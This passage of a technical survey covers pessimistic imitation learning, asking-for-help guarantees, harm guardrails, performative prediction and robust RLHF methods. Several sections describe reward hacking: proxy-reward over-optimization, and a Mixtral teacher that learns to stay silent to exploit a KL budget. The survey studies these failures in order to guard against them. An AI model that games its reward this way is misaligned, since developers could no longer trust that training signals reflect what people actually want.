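Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, applied the same idea to copying a demonstrator. The hypotheses are now policies that the demonstrator might be following, and the rule for the set is

```
keep a policy if   its weight  ≥  α · ( its weight + the weights of all more probable policies )
```

For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any policy in the set gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator spends the remainder on asking the demonstrator to act. Suppose a driving system must either brake or continue, and α is 0.1:

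| Policy | Posterior weight | Weight as a share of the running total | In the set? | Brake | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.38 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.16 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | No | – | – |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No | – | – |
| Minimum over the set | | | | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The imitator brakes with probability 0.2, continues with probability 0.1 and asks for help with probability 0.7. An ordinary Bayesian imitator that averaged the first three policies would brake with probability 0.73 and never ask for help.

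If the true policy is in the set, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action on its own than the demonstrator would be. Asking can still raise an action's total probability above the demonstrator's, because the demonstrator may choose the same action when asked. If policy 1 is the true one, the car continues with probability 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.17, compared with 0.10 if the demonstrator did all the driving. At any single step, no action can become more than twice as likely as it would be under the demonstrator, and an action the demonstrator would never take remains impossible.

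These small increases can compound over many steps. Cohen and colleagues prove that events rare enough under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator, but their bound is very loose. With two actions, 1,000 steps, an α of 0.001 and a prior weight of 0.01 on the true policy, it is useful only for events whose probability is below about 10^-730,000.

### How asking lets caution shrink

The imitator updates its weights only when the demonstrator acts. Its own actions never count as evidence about the demonstrator, so it can't confirm its beliefs by acting on them. Virtual adversarial training, by contrast, uses the model's own prediction as the target, so it can reinforce a wrong prediction.

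Suppose the driving system asks for help and the demonstrator brakes. Multiplying each policy's weight by the probability it gave to braking changes the first three weights from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15 to 0.45, 0.21 and 0.03. Policy 3 now falls below the threshold and leaves the set, and policies 4 and 5 stay out whatever they predicted. If the same situation recurs, the imitator asks with probability 0.2 instead of 0.7. If the demonstrator had continued, the first three policies would all have stayed, and the imitator would still ask with a probability of at least 0.7. The imitator's caution depends on whether the remaining policies disagree, so it shrinks when an answer settles the disagreement.

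The formal result limits the expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities over an unlimited future:

```
expected sum of (asking probability)³   ≤   (number of actions) · (24/w + 12) / α³
```

Here w is the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy. The total number of questions can still be infinite. If the probability of asking at step t were one over the square root of t, the cubes of these probabilities would have a finite sum, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and never stop asking. The bound forces the frequency of asking towards zero, though possibly very late. With the same two actions, α and prior weight as before, it allows the imitator to ask at each of the first 4.8 trillion steps.

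A toy simulation went much better than that. The demonstrator was a travel agent who chose restaurant features for three fussy clients, and the imitator started with about half a million candidate policies. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked the demonstrator an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit over bad recommendations. But the same three clients kept returning, so the imitator could apply what it learned from one answer to later requests.

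An agent needs some outside help when mistakes can be permanent. If one of two untried actions leads to lasting success and the other to lasting ruin, the agent cannot work out which is which by reasoning alone. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that in general an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The rate of asking can fall to zero if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless.

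The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extends this to earning high reward, and compares the agent with the mentor from the same starting point. Its agent asks the mentor for help when a situation is too unlike those it has seen, which assumes that knowledge carries over between similar situations. The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. In ten dimensions, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about four million times as many steps.

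### A reference policy that doesn't understate risk

When developers tune a language model with a KL penalty, the reference policy is usually a model trained to imitate people. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this penalty offers little protection in new situations if the reference is an ordinary Bayesian imitator. An open-minded imitator assigns some probability to behaviour that people would never show, and a reward-seeking agent can exploit that probability.

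The proof uses a hypothesis similar to the fatal world-model. For any simple event that hasn't happened yet, one of the imitator's hypotheses is that people behave normally until the event and then pursue the agent's reward almost perfectly. If describing this switch takes 20 extra bits of program, the hypothesis keeps about a millionth of the weight of the hypothesis that people always behave normally. A policy that makes the switch therefore adds at most about 14 nats of KL divergence over its entire future (a nat is the unit when using natural logarithms). More training data helps only by making the remaining unprecedented events more complicated, which happens extremely slowly.

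The team looked for the same pattern in a language model, Mixtral. The tuned model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the untuned model over a whole conversation, it learned to say nothing, because an empty exchange earned a neutral score and staying silent added almost no further divergence. GPT-3.5 rated the untuned model's conversations better 89 percent of the time. Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayesian imitator and silence isn't a catastrophe, so the experiment supports the mechanism more than the theorem. It shows that a small one-off divergence can lead to a lasting change in behaviour.

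Cohen and colleagues propose the pessimistic imitator as the reference instead. Suppose policy 1 in the driving example is the true one, and a tuned policy always continues. The tuned policy's divergence is 2.30 nats from the demonstrator, 1.30 from the average of the first three policies, and 2.30 from the pessimistic minimum. As long as the true policy is in the set, the minimum never exceeds the demonstrator's probability, so a penalty based on the minimum is never smaller than one based on the demonstrator.

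Sometimes no policy fits within the budget, and the agent has to ask for help. Nobody has tested this remedy, because no practical approximation of the imitator exists. An ensemble could stand in for the set of plausible policies, but the team hesitates to recommend one where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers them all. Members of Q-learning ensembles share errors, which suggests that such an argument would be hard to make.

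### The prior-weight condition

All these guarantees need the true hypothesis to stay in the set. Bad luck can temporarily make it look improbable, but Bayes' rule limits how far it can fall. The chance that its weight ever drops below a fraction δ of its prior weight is at most δ. A true policy with a prior weight of 0.01 therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of ever falling below 0.0005, and an α under 0.0005 keeps it in the set with at least 95 percent probability. For the imitator, the general result is

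```
P( the true policy is always in the set )  ≥  1 − α / w
```

When α is 0.1, a prior weight of 0.5 gives a guarantee of only 80 percent, and a prior weight of 0.1 or less gives no guarantee.

In the driving example, the true policy might be number 5, under which the demonstrator always brakes. The imitator has excluded that policy, so it would wrongly continue 10 percent of the time without asking. An α of 0.01 would have kept policy 5 in the set and reduced that probability to zero.

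Designers can't calculate the right α, because they don't know which hypothesis is true or what prior weight it has. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say they have no general guidance on estimating that weight. A smaller α is safer, but making it ten times smaller raises the bound on asking a thousandfold. Adding hypotheses makes it more likely that one of them is right, but leaves less prior weight for each.

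Starting with a long run of demonstrations helps, because the resulting posterior weights can serve as new priors. If each demonstration rules out half the remaining weight, 20 of them raise the true policy's weight about a millionfold. But the true policy's weight hardly rises if most of the wrong policies differ from it only in situations that haven't come up yet.

### Blocking actions that a plausible theory calls harmful

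Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use the same kind of set to build a guardrail for a separate agent. The guardrail estimates a proposed action's probability of harm as the highest probability given by any theory in the set, and blocks the action if that estimate is above a limit. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never below the true probability of harm.

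The team tried this on a game with ten possible actions in which an unusually high reward sets off an explosion and ends the episode. With α near 1, the guardrail blocked little and explosions were frequent. It blocked almost everything when α was near 0, so both explosions and rewards were low. At values in between, it did sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse than a guardrail that averaged over all the theories.

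The game has 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally likely at the start, so a 95 percent guarantee requires an α below 0.00005. At values that low, the guardrail probably blocks nearly everything. Even in a game this small, no single value of α seems to give both the guarantee and useful behaviour.

Average coverage was misleading too. With a large α, the guardrail's estimates were at or above the true probability of harm more often than the theory required, but mainly for the safer actions. For actions with a 50 percent chance of causing an explosion, its estimates were usually too low. The calibration of such a guardrail should therefore be tested separately for dangerous actions. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour to reduce the excess caution, but they didn't include one in the experiment.

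### When every hypothesis is wrong

No value of α helps if the true hypothesis isn't among the candidates. Suppose a crossing is foggy a tenth of the time, and a driver always stops there in fog but only half the time in clear weather. The imitator's candidate policies ignore the weather and stop with a probability of 0.50, 0.55 or 0.60. The driver stops 55 percent of the time overall, so as evidence accumulates, the middle policy becomes the only one left in the set.

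The imitator's hypotheses then agree, so it stops asking for help, even though it drives through the fog 45 percent of the time. More demonstrations would make it more certain without correcting the error. Agreement among hypotheses is evidence of accuracy only if at least one of them could represent the truth. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this assumption a main weakness of their results. They hope a close approximation to the true policy would be enough, but they don't prove it.

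### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction can also alter the event it describes, as when a bank fails because a forecast of its failure frightens depositors. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor to match the Bayesian posterior for a fixed dataset. The predictor may forecast the effects of publishing its answers, but it gets no feedback from those effects during that training run, so its target posterior stays fixed.

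The difficulty returns when someone has to choose which prediction to publish. If publishing a 5 percent risk that a bank will fail keeps depositors calm, and publishing a 90 percent risk starts a run, either forecast could be accurate once published. In other cases, no forecast would stay accurate after publication. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to a separate program with explicit safety criteria. When no forecast would stay accurate, the program can pick the one that comes closest.

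The proposal still requires at least one correct causal model among its hypotheses, and its safety results are relative to the posterior, which can miss a hazard. The consequences of published predictions may also enter the dataset for a later training run, so one model's predictions can help shape the next model's target. Researchers study this kind of feedback as performative prediction.

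## What theory says when the uncertainty set moves with the learner, 2018 to 2026

Two bodies of theory deal with training targets that change whenever the model changes. Operations researchers study uncertainty sets that depend on the decision, and machine-learning researchers study *performative prediction*, in which deploying a model changes the data it later receives.

A single yes/no question can show the main effects. Suppose several people have judged whether a chatbot's answer is helpful, and a share q of them said yes. A model's confidence, s, is the probability it gives to "yes". The figures for this example are original calculations, not published results.

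### A chi-squared set around one probability

If the true probability of "yes" is p, the model's average loss is

```
loss(p, s)  =  − p · log s  −  (1 − p) · log(1 − s)
```

which is lowest when s equals p. Now let an adversary replace p with any p' whose *chi-squared divergence* from p is at most ρ. For a yes/no question, the divergence is (p' − p)² / ( p(1 − p) ), so the adversary can move p by at most

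```
radius(p)  =  √( ρ · p · (1 − p) )
```

With ρ at 0.1, this radius is 0.158 around 0.5, 0.095 around 0.9, 0.031 around 0.99 and zero at certainty. These are also the standard errors of a share estimated from ten answers, so the set roughly allows for the sampling error from asking only ten people.

The loss is linear in p, so the worst case lies at one end of the range. The adversary lowers p when the model gives "yes" a probability above one half and raises p when that probability is below one half.

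### Danskin's theorem

Suppose first that the set is fixed, with its centre at the observed share q. Danskin's theorem, which allows training to treat the worst case as a constant, then applies. In the form that Goktas and Greenwald (2021) give in *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games*, it reads

```
V(x)              =  max over y in Y of  f(x, y)

gradient of V(x)  =  gradient of f(x, y*) with respect to x,  y* held constant
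```

where y* is the worst case at x. A change in x has two effects on the worst-case loss. It changes the loss at the current worst case, and it may also move the worst case somewhere else. The second effect vanishes for very small changes, because y* is already the adversary's best choice and the limits on that choice stay where they are.

If q is 0.9 and the model's confidence is 0.95, the adversary picks 0.805. The gradient with respect to the model's log-odds is the difference between the model's confidence and the adversary's pick, 0.145, whether or not the calculation includes the adversary's response. Training lowers the confidence to 0.805, where the difference is zero.

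If q is 0.6, the adversary can pick any value from 0.445 to 0.755. It picks 0.445 when the model leans towards "yes" and 0.755 when the model leans towards "no", so the model's best confidence is exactly 0.5, as it is for every q between about 0.35 and 0.65. Kim and colleagues' DPO-PRO uses a set of this kind around an outside preference score.

In this first case, the caution depends on q and ρ, not on the model's confidence. If the designers also shrink ρ in proportion to the number of answers, the caution decreases as evidence accumulates.

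### What freezing leaves out

Danskin's theorem fails when the adversary's limits depend on x. Goktas and Greenwald give a small example:

```
minimize over x:   the maximum over y of   x² + y + 1,
where x and y lie between −1 and 1 and x + y ≤ 0
```

Suppose the loss is x² + y + 1 and y can be at most −x, so the worst y is −x. With y held fixed, the gradient in x is 2x, which is zero at x = 0, where the loss is 1. But raising x also lowers the upper limit on y. When the gradient includes this effect, the learner minimizes x² − x + 1, which reaches its minimum of 0.75 at x = ½.

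The frozen gradient lacks a term of −1. Goktas and Greenwald show that, in general, it lacks one term for each constraint. That term is the constraint's gradient with respect to x times a multiplier, which measures how much the adversary would gain if the constraint loosened slightly.

The point x = 0 is stable because no other x does better if the ceiling on y stays where x = 0 puts it. Freezing the set gives the best response to the current set, whereas finding the optimum also requires accounting for how the response changes the set.

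The order of play also matters. When the uncertainty set is fixed and the loss is suitably curved, the result is the same whichever side moves first. In this example, the loss is 0.75 if the learner moves first. If the adversary moves first, it can choose y = 1, which forces x to −1 and makes the loss 3. The solution therefore can't be treated as an equilibrium between players who move simultaneously.

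The simplest case of runaway caution is the earlier yes/no question when the set is centred on the model's own confidence s and training uses no labels. In each round the model fits the worst case of a frozen set, and the set then moves to the new confidence. A model that starts at 0.9 goes to 0.805, 0.680, 0.532 and then 0.5, where it stays. One that starts at 0.99 takes six rounds to reach 0.5. Every starting confidence strictly between 0 and 1 ends at this point of indifference, even though the model receives no new evidence.

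### Anticipating how the set will move

The alternative to freezing the uncertainty set is to keep its dependence on the learner in the optimization. Luo and Mehrotra work this out for five kinds of set. Two limit averages such as the mean and variance, and the others limit the distance from a central distribution. These distances include the φ-divergences, such as chi-squared and KL. When there are finitely many scenarios, duality turns the inner maximization into a minimization with finitely many constraints, so the whole problem can be written as a single minimization. But that problem is often non-convex with many local minima, and solving it reliably takes global search methods that are impractical for a large neural network.

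*On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2026) measures the benefit of letting the uncertainty set depend on the decision. In one problem, a seller chooses prices and stocks for several products, and the set of plausible demand distributions shifts with the prices. Compared with a set that ignores prices, the shifting set reduced post-decision disappointment, the amount by which results fall short of what the optimization promised, by up to 65 percent on average. In a second problem, about where to open facilities, a decision-dependent set lowered costs on new data by up to 7 percent on average.

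The plans disappointed less partly because their expected costs were higher to begin with. Solving the larger pricing problems took 2 to 25 times as long. The gains also depend on the analyst supplying a formula for how demand responds to prices.

### When retraining settles

Usually nobody has such a formula, and developers simply retrain on whatever data the last model produced. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analysed this in *Performative Prediction*. In one of their examples, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and define two goals:

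```
optimal:  θ minimizes            the average loss of θ   on data from D(θ)

stable:   θ' = θ minimizes       the average loss of θ'  on data from D(θ)
```

Finding an optimal model requires comparing each candidate on the data it would itself produce. A stable model only has to be the best one for the data it has already produced, so retraining on that data returns the same model. Training against an uncertainty set centred on the model fits this scheme if D(θ), the distribution that model θ produces, is the worst-case distribution in the set around θ.

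Whether retraining converges depends on three quantities. The first, ε, is the most that the data distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit, measured by the average distance that probability has to travel. The second, β, limits how strongly a change in the data changes the gradient. The third, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss. One round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, so retraining converges to a single stable point if

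```
ε  <  γ / β
```

If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds bring the model about a thousand times closer to the stable point.

Perdomo and colleagues show that dropping any of the assumptions can stop retraining from converging. If the loss lacks curvature, retraining may alternate forever between two extreme models, however weakly the data respond. Retraining can also fail when the response jumps. Suppose the outcome is 1 when the prediction is at most ½ and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 0 produces the outcome 1, so the next prediction is 1, which produces the outcome 0. No prediction is stable, although ½ is optimal.

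The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the unlabelled yes/no question, the gap between two models with confidences near 0.77 grows by about 20 percent per round, because the less confident model has a wider uncertainty set. Both models still end at 0.5, where the adversary's push changes direction.

### What an outside anchor does

If we add a loss on the real answers (the labels), with q at 0.9, and weight it equally with the loss on the frozen worst case, the model's confidence settles at 0.766 wherever it starts. Near that point, the gap between two models shrinks by 40 percent per round instead of growing by 20 percent.

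*Partially Performative Prediction*, by Lee and Zrnic (2026), gives the general rule. If a share α of the data doesn't respond to the model, retraining tolerates stronger feedback from the rest:

```
ε  <  γ / ( (1 − α) · β )
```

When half the data is unaffected, the tolerable sensitivity doubles. This matches the example, where the equally weighted labels halve the growth factor from 1.2 to 0.6.

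Convergence doesn't guarantee a useful answer. If the label term has less than about 28 percent of the total weight, the model still ends at 0.5, even though nine people in ten said yes. With equal weights, its confidence settles at 0.766, below the 0.805 that the fixed set gave, because the radius now depends on the model's own confidence and is slightly wider around 0.766 than around 0.9.

Hardt (2026) shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that even a weak anchor can overcome strong feedback if training also penalizes large predictions. In the simplest version, a video platform predicts how long people will watch, and the average outcome is a · signal + b · prediction. The signal is the video's quality, which the model can't affect, and b is the strength of the feedback. With a penalty of size d, each round gives

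```
next prediction  =  ( a · signal  +  b · prediction ) / ( 1 + d )
```

This converges when b is between −(1 + d) and 1 + d. If a is 0.1 and b is 2, retraining without a penalty diverges. With a penalty of d = 4, it converges to one-thirtieth of the signal. The videos are then in the right order, but the predicted differences between them are far too small, which is a problem for a safety method that relies on the size of a probability.

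Another problem can remain after retraining has settled. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an estimate contains both the sampling error of the latest batch and errors inherited from earlier models, which influenced that batch. Gao and colleagues found in experiments that ordinary confidence regions can miss the stable point much too often. One of the systems they tested routes questions between language models and influences its own later training data.

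In the example of the labelled yes/no question, if people supplied a fresh sample of answers in each round, a 95 percent interval based on the latest round alone would contain the stable point about 88 percent of the time. If errors shrank by only 10 percent per round instead of 40, it would contain the stable point about 61 percent of the time. An uncertainty set sized from the latest batch would be too small for the same reason.

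### Robust retraining with a moving centre and radius

Two groups have combined performative prediction with uncertainty sets directly. In *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) put the centre of the set at an estimate of D(θ). Their algorithm freezes the set at the previous model, finds the best model for the worst case in it, and repeats. This converges to a stable point if

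```
ε  <  ( γ + extra curvature ) / β
```

The extra curvature comes from the uncertainty set. For some losses and sets, training for the worst case is the same as penalizing large parameters, and a larger radius increases the penalty. If β is 1, γ is 0.1 and the set adds 0.2 to γ, the tolerable sensitivity rises from 0.1 to 0.3. A robust method with a fixed radius can therefore be more stable than ordinary retraining, even though the set's centre moves.

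Jia and colleagues tested this in a simulation of loan applicants who change their financial details to look safer. With 200 training examples and 50 trials, the robust method had little advantage when applicants responded weakly but did consistently better when they responded strongly. It still diverged when the response was too strong. Because the uncertainty set was equivalent to a standard penalty in this test, the results show that the penalty helps but can't show whether the worst-case reasoning adds anything.

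Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026) also let the radius depend on the model, in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*. They penalize the adversary for moving the data instead of setting a hard limit, and a larger penalty weight acts like a smaller uncertainty set. They prove that retraining converges under several conditions, including that the weight stays between two positive bounds and doesn't change too abruptly compared with the curvature of the loss.

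The upper bound on the price keeps the set from shrinking to nothing. This proof relies on that and on the set's radius changing at a bounded rate. The chi-squared set around a model's own confidence meets neither condition, because at certainty it shrinks to nothing and its radius changes infinitely fast.

Wang and colleagues also allow for an imperfect search. If the search misses the worst case by a little, the models settle near the stable point instead of on it. This result does not help with catastrophic overfitting, where the search misses by a lot.

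### A stable mixture without the condition

All these results assume a limit on how strongly the data respond to predictions. This assumption excludes many real decisions, because institutions often act on a threshold. For example, some schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so a tiny change in a prediction can cause a jump in the outcome.

Farina and Perdomo (2026) removed the limit in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* by allowing the learner to randomize. Their result uses *regret*, the learner's total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same data. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round goes to zero whatever data arrive. Take the models from all T rounds and, for each prediction, draw one of them at random. On average over the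 data that this mixture produces, no single model would do better by more than

```
regret / T
```

No-regret guarantees hold even against an opponent that sees each model before choosing the data, so they also hold when the data respond to the model. The remaining differences, between each sampled data point and its average, cancel out in expectation. The proof does not depend on the response being weak or smooth.

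The earlier example, in which a prediction above one half produces the outcome 0, illustrates the result. Retraining on only the latest outcome makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1. Retraining on all past outcomes, starting from a prediction of 0, gives the sequence 0, 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗ and so on, which approaches ½. No single stable prediction exists, but the mixture becomes stable, and in this case it also approaches the optimum.

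Randomizing is hard to avoid in general. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding a single stable model is PPAD-complete once the feedback exceeds the usual threshold, making it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Finding a stable mixture of models takes much less computation. If the gradient bound, the curvature and the width of the parameter space are all 1, then 1,000 rounds of gradient descent guarantee a stability gap of at most 0.004. Without curvature, the bound on the gap is 0.047.

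The theorem also covers several learners whose models jointly influence the data. But the regret bounds it draws on require convex or nearly convex losses, which neural networks don't have. Developers also normally release the last model instead of a random draw from all the earlier ones. The result therefore gives reason to think that training on a long history can dampen cycles in the methods from earlier sections, but it doesn't guarantee this.

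### Why a stable model can be a bad one

Researchers often aim for stability because it is easy to check. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) explains that retraining a model once shows whether it is stable, whereas confirming that it is optimal requires comparing it with every other model on the data each would produce. In general, neither property implies the other.

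Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the data respond weakly to the deployed model and the loss isn't too sensitive to the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows how weak this guarantee can be. In one example, the loss is −θz + θ²/2, and deploying θ makes every data point z equal to 0.75θ. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 each time, so it converges to zero. But the loss of a deployed model is −0.25θ², which is highest at zero. If θ may range from −10 to 10, the best models are at the two ends, and retraining moves towards the worst one. The theorem guarantees only that the optimum lies within 15 of the stable point, which tells us nothing new because every allowed model is within 10 of it.

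In Hardt's video example, with a at 0.1, b at 2 and no penalty, the only stable point is to predict −0.1 times the signal, which ranks the best videos last. These predictions are perfectly accurate because low predictions cause low viewing, so comparing them with outcomes would reveal no problem. Retraining moves away from this point unless it starts exactly there.

Optimal models can have the opposite fault. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a forecast makes the more likely side of a coin even more likely. Suppose the chance of that side is 70 percent plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 percent. The stable forecast is 75 percent, and the coin lands that way 75 percent of the time. A forecast of 83 percent has the lowest squared error, even though the coin then lands that way only 77 percent of the time, because exaggerating the forecast makes the coin more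 predictable.

In the yes/no question, this incentive can push the model towards certainty when the uncertainty set is centred on the model's own confidence. Suppose that training has no labels and uses the full gradient, including the effect of each update on the set. If the model's confidence in "yes" starts between about 0.35 and 0.65, it still returns to 0.5. It rises towards 1 if it starts above that range and falls towards 0 if it starts below.

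This training rewards confidence for two reasons. The uncertainty set is centred on the model's own forecast, so most of the loss comes from scoring that forecast against itself, and that part is zero at certainty. The set's radius also shrinks as the model becomes more confident. If the radius stayed at 0.15, a model that started at 0.9 would stop at about 0.94, but with a shrinking radius nothing stops it before certainty.

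The final results for q = 0.9 are below, with the loss on people's real answers in the last column. The lowest possible value is 0.325, at a confidence of 0.9.

| Centre of the set | Gradient | Separate label term? | Result from 0.9 | Result from 0.6 | Loss on real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "yes" answers | Frozen or full | No | 0.805 | 0.805 | 0.359 |
| Model's confidence | Frozen | No | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
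| Model's confidence | Frozen | Yes | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0.385 |
| Model's confidence | Full | No | Towards 1 | 0.5 | Grows without limit, or 0.693 |
| Model's confidence | Full | Yes | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.461 |

The third and fifth rows use the same labels and the same definition of total training loss. The full gradient minimizes that loss and reaches 0.67, compared with 1.09 at the stable point, but the stable point predicts people's answers better. The full gradient lowers its loss mainly by narrowing the set, which doesn't affect what people think of the chatbot's answer.

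The seller who takes the effect of prices into account is in a different position, because customers do respond to prices. Anticipating how the set will move is useful when the set describes a response in the world. When it describes only the model's own estimates, the full gradient lets the model lower its loss without learning anything. Freezing the set removes that incentive, but then only the labels keep the model from drifting towards indifference.

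## Pessimism about learned rewards and preferences, 2023 to 2026

Human labels can correct a reward model's estimates only where people have supplied them. As developers tune a language model, the answers the reward model scores look less and less like the ones people judged, so its errors can grow even though it has not changed.

### Reward over-optimization

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) describes the typical pattern of *reward over-optimization*, also known as reward hacking, found in a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its score from the reward model used in training kept rising. Its score from a stronger "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgement, rose at first and then fell.

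The same thing can happen without training the policy. In *best-of-N* selection, a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tried this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent with 512 answers, because a larger N makes it more likely that a wrong answer has an inflated score.

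The usual safeguard in training is a penalty for KL divergence from a reference policy. Gupta and colleagues object that this penalty measures only how far the answers have moved, not how reliable the scores are for those answers. A weak penalty lets the policy over-optimize, while a strong one blocks real improvements along with over-optimization.

Another common remedy is to train several reward models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three ways to combine their scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose three models each give one answer a score of 2, and give another answer scores of 1, 3 and 5. The second answer has the higher average (3 against 2), but the first has the higher minimum (2 against 1) and the higher average minus half the variance (2 against 1.67).

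The paper argues for a reward model that outputs a whole distribution of scores instead. An adversary can then shift this distribution but pays τ for each nat of KL divergence, and the worst case has a simple formula:

```
effective reward  =  − τ · log( average of exp( − r / τ ) )
```

For a normal distribution, this equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ, so the variance rule is a special case. In all these rules, the set stays fixed after the reward models are trained. Like ensembles of Q-networks, these rules cannot detect an error that all the reward models share.

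### The worst reward that still fits the data

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* replaces the ensemble with an adversary that may choose any reward function but pays for fitting the preference data badly. The method, Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), starts from this problem:

```
maximize over policies π:   the minimum over rewards r of

    η · [ average r of π's answers  −  average r of baseline answers
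          −  β · KL( π ‖ reference ) ]
    +  loss of r on the preference data
```

The weight η sets how much the adversary gains by lowering the policy's reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the baseline is there because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. In the experiments, the baseline answers are those that people or other models preferred in the dataset.

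Searching over all reward functions would be impractical, but three steps remove the search:

1. Swap the order, so that the reward moves first and the policy responds. If the class of rewards is suitably convex, this gives the same policy.
2. Solve for the policy. For any reward r, the best policy is proportional to the reference policy times exp(r/β).
3. Rewrite the reward in terms of that policy, as in DPO. The normalizing constants cancel, and the only part of the adversary's term that still depends on the policy is −β times the log-probability of the baseline answer.

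What remains is a single loss with no visible adversary:

```
total loss  =  DPO loss  +  η · β · average of [ − log π( preferred answer ) ]
```

The added term is an ordinary imitation loss. Many developers already used one alongside DPO, and this derivation gives a reason for it.

Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only data point is that A beat B. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of B's probability to A's, so it is lowest when B has no probability, however A and C share the rest. DPO may therefore give C a probability of 0.5. Because the policy is also an implicit reward model, it would then rate C above A by about 1.5β, although nobody has judged C. The imitation term in RPO is lowest when A has all the probability, so RPO chooses A, and would do so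 even if C were the best answer.

The set is fixed here because the class of rewards and the data don't change. Only the worst reward depends on the policy. In theory, the caution shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, because the proof sets η in proportion to one over the square root of that number. The policy then does nearly as well as any other policy that the data cover, provided the true reward is in the class. The bound also contains the factor (1 + exp(R))², where R is the largest possible reward, which exceeds 22,000 when R is 5. In practice, the team set η to 0.005 because it worked well on test data.

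The experiments used two language models with about 7 billion parameters. During DPO training, the probability of the preferred answers fell steadily, and RPO greatly reduced the fall. An imitation loss does this by construction, so the smaller fall is weak evidence of better answers. GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's in 56 percent of comparisons for one model and 54 percent for the other. With 150 prompts the standard error is about 4 points, so neither result is clearly better than even. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests, RPO's length-corrected win rate was 23.3 percent against DPO's 21.2 for the first model, and 15.5 against 15.4 for the second.

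In a later comparison, however, RPO did worse than DPO. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, ran the released RPO code on a summarization task. RPO's summaries beat human summaries 34.0 percent of the time, compared with 38.8 percent for DPO's.

RPO's practical loss also doesn't measure how uncertain each answer's reward is. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives the simplest case where this matters, in which one of two answers has a slightly higher estimated reward but that estimate is much less certain. The paper also removes RPO's need for a baseline policy that the data are known to cover.

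Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, calculate the uncertainty in each answer's reward from the number of comparisons. The reward can lie anywhere within a radius κ of its estimate. The lower end of that range is the worst case for every policy, so the method subtracts κ from the estimate. Suppose two answers have estimated rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, radii of 0.5 and 0.1, and equal probability under the reference policy. With β at 0.5, ordinary tuning gives the first answer a 55 percent probability, and the robust version gives it 35 percent.

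The data determine this set directly, and quadrupling every comparison count halves κ. But the formula works only if a chain of comparisons links all the answers, and two people rarely judge the same long answer. For their language-model test, Ahmed and colleagues replaced the counts with a score based on the model's own preference between two answers, so the test provides little evidence about the count-based radius. Accuracy on preference pairs stayed at 58 percent. In a simulated grid with risky and safe actions, where they could use counts, the robust policy scored 0.609 against DPO's 0.570 and broke 73 percent fewer constraints.

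### When the uncertain thing is a preference

A reward function ranks all answers on one scale, but a group of people might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single scale can represent. Gupta and colleagues therefore work with a preference function p(y, y'), the probability that people prefer answer y to answer y'. A policy's value is the probability that people prefer its answer to an opponent's.

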